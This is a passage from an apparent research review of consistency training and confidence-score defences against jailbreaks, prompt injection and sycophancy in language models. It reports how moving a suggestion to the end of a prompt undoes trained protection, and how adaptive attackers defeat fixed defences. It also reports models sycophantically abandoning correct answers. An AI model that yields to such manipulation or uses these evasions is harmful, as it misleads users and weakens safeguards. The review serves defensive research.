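The jailbreak tests combined attack types from the training data and new ones into a single rate, so they don't show how well the defence generalises. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) separates training from test more clearly, with 100 harmful requests for each. But both sets use the same jailbreak format, so the results don't show how well the defence handles new types of attack.

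In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested generalisation directly. They trained two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, to ignore a user's suggested answer to a multiple-choice question. In training, the suggestion always came before the question. Besides output and activation training, they used two newer methods. One, from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), matches the model's attention, or how heavily it draws on each part of the question. The other, rate matching, rewards a model for choosing the suggested answer about as often with the suggestion as without it.

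All four methods made the models less likely to abandon a correct answer for a wrong suggestion. On Gemma, output training and rate matching prevented at least three quarters of these flips, and the other two methods prevented about half. The methods helped less against five other kinds of misleading cue, such as worked examples with wrong answers. Output training hardly helped Llama with these cues.

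An attacker could also undo most of the protection by moving the suggestion, a single sentence, to the very end of the prompt. With the suggestion there, activation and attention training prevented less than a tenth of the flips on both models, and output training made Llama worse than before. Varying the suggestion's position during output training made the defence work at the end too, but halved its effect on Llama when the suggestion came first. Adversarially trained image classifiers and Go programs also resisted mainly the attacks they had trained on.

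Gupta and colleagues also measured the effect of correct suggestions. They took questions that a model got wrong on its own and suggested either the correct answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of suggestion more than half the time. After training, they followed both much less often, and the drop was about the same for each.

The training data help to explain this. Only 239 of the 1,213 suggestions (about 20%) were correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model had no reason to rely on them. Output training also uses the model's own clean answer as the target, even when that answer is wrong. For Gemma, the target disagreed with the suggestion in 144 of the 239 cases where the suggestion was correct, and in those 144 the training taught the model to keep a wrong answer.

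Using the known correct answers to choose better targets didn't solve the problem. The models stayed more responsive to correct suggestions, but they also resisted wrong ones less. Gupta and colleagues describe a more promising result from reinforcement learning. Half of the suggestions were correct, and the models earned a reward for every correct answer. They kept performing well when the suggestion was right.

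Gemma's advantage on unfamiliar cues mostly disappeared when the researchers corrected for its tendency to answer "D". After rate matching, it gave that answer to 54% of questions that contained no suggestion. A model that favours D will seem to resist suggestions of A, B or C, whatever it has learned about suggestions. Llama's advantage remained after the correction.

### Why confidence scores didn't help

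Another defence tries to stabilise a conversation by reminding the model how sure it was. Confidence-aware response generation calculates a score from the probabilities that the model gave to the words of its answer:

confidence = exp( average of log p(w) over the answer's words w ).

The software adds this score to the conversation, so the model sees it when the user objects. *Firm or Fickle?* reported that this kept ordinary models' accuracy stable under pressure. Li and colleagues found that it didn't help reasoning models in their eight-round test.

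The scores carried little information. They averaged 93.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, and their correlation with correctness was 0.07. A correct answer had a higher score than an incorrect one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Li and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning makes a model confident in whatever answer it reaches. Flips were slightly more common at low scores, with a rate of 9.3% in the bottom third and 6.2% in the top third. But telling a model that it is unsure gives it no reason to keep a correct answer.

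Li and colleagues also replaced the confidence scores with random numbers between 50% and 100%. GPT-5.1's accuracy under pressure was then 98.88%, compared with 98.29% with scores from the answer alone and 98.50% with no scores. They propose that adding any confidence score steadies a model. Chance is a simpler explanation, because GPT-5.1's accuracy with no scores was 98.92% in their main experiment, and its two results with no scores differ by more than the apparent benefit of random ones. The test shows that confidence scores didn't help a model that was already right nearly all the time, but it provides little evidence about whether random scores would help a weaker model.

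### The cost of checking everything

Checking all of a system's probabilities together, rather than one rule at a time, is practical for small sets, such as the 14 forecasts about one stock's return. In general, though, deciding whether a list of probabilities for logically related claims fits any single distribution is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but a solution is easy to verify once found.

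Checking whether a set of probabilities is coherent is computationally hard, even when every claim has a probability of 100%. Those probabilities are coherent exactly when all the claims can be true together, so a program that checks coherence can also decide whether a set of logical conditions can be satisfied, which is a standard NP-complete problem. Listing every possible outcome soon becomes impractical, since 30 separate yes-or-no events have more than a billion combinations.

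This worst-case limit also affects attackers, but they need only one contradiction, which may involve just two or three answers.

### Consistently wrong, or too rigid

A perfectly consistent model can still give bad answers. Consistency training teaches a model to respond to manipulated prompts as it does to clean ones, so a model that gives harmful answers to plain requests could learn to give them to manipulated requests too. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by training only on requests that the model refused when asked plainly. Gupta and colleagues cite experiments by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic.

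A system that ignores manipulation may also ignore good evidence. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and honest users object to 60% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. In 100 conversations, they make 12 justified objections and 4 unjustified ones, so the model should usually reconsider. An adversary who objects to every right answer and no wrong ones makes 80 unjustified objections. If the model switched answers after every objection, and every switch from a wrong answer led to the right one, switching would improve its accuracy only if fewer than one in eleven users were adversaries.

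The trade-off is this severe only because the objections contain no reasons. If a user points out an arithmetic error, the model can check the arithmetic without knowing who the user is. The suggestions that Gupta and colleagues tested also contained no reasons, so their results don't show whether consistency training makes a model ignore arguments. They cite other 2026 work that found that suppressing sycophancy can make models worse at changing their answers for good reasons. In a 2025 study by Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, training a model only to resist persuasion had a similar effect, while training it on examples of both good and bad persuasion could teach it when to accept persuasion.

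### Does partial consistency raise the attacker's cost?

Defenders of these methods can reply that an imperfect defence can still help, because an attacker who needs more attempts, computing power or skill may give up. The evidence partly supports this. In the prompting experiment, an attacker testing random pairs would have needed about 9 on average to find a strong negation violation before the new instruction and 35 afterwards. But the effort required depends on the easiest rule to break, and an attacker who would accept any contradiction could turn to Bayes' rule, where more than two thirds of the sets contained one.

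In chess, letting Leela search longer reduced its contradictions by a smaller factor than it increased the computation, so the defender's computation rose faster than the number of positions an attacker sampling at random would have to try. An attacker can also offset much of that extra work with a directed search. Go is more favourable to the defender, because KataGo needed far less computation to learn to resist attacks than its adversary needed to find them, although the last attacker still won most of its games.

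The jailbreak success rate on Gemini fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, or about 31 successes among 1,068 test prompts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 34 attempts on average instead of 1.5. Real attackers need fewer because they can study which attacks still work and reuse them. In browser tests, for example, GPT-5.5 resisted nearly all fixed injections, but injections succeeded far more often once the attacker could revise them. Neither Irpan and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues tested an attacker who adapts to the training, so their results show that old attacks fail more often, but not how hard it would be to develop a new one.
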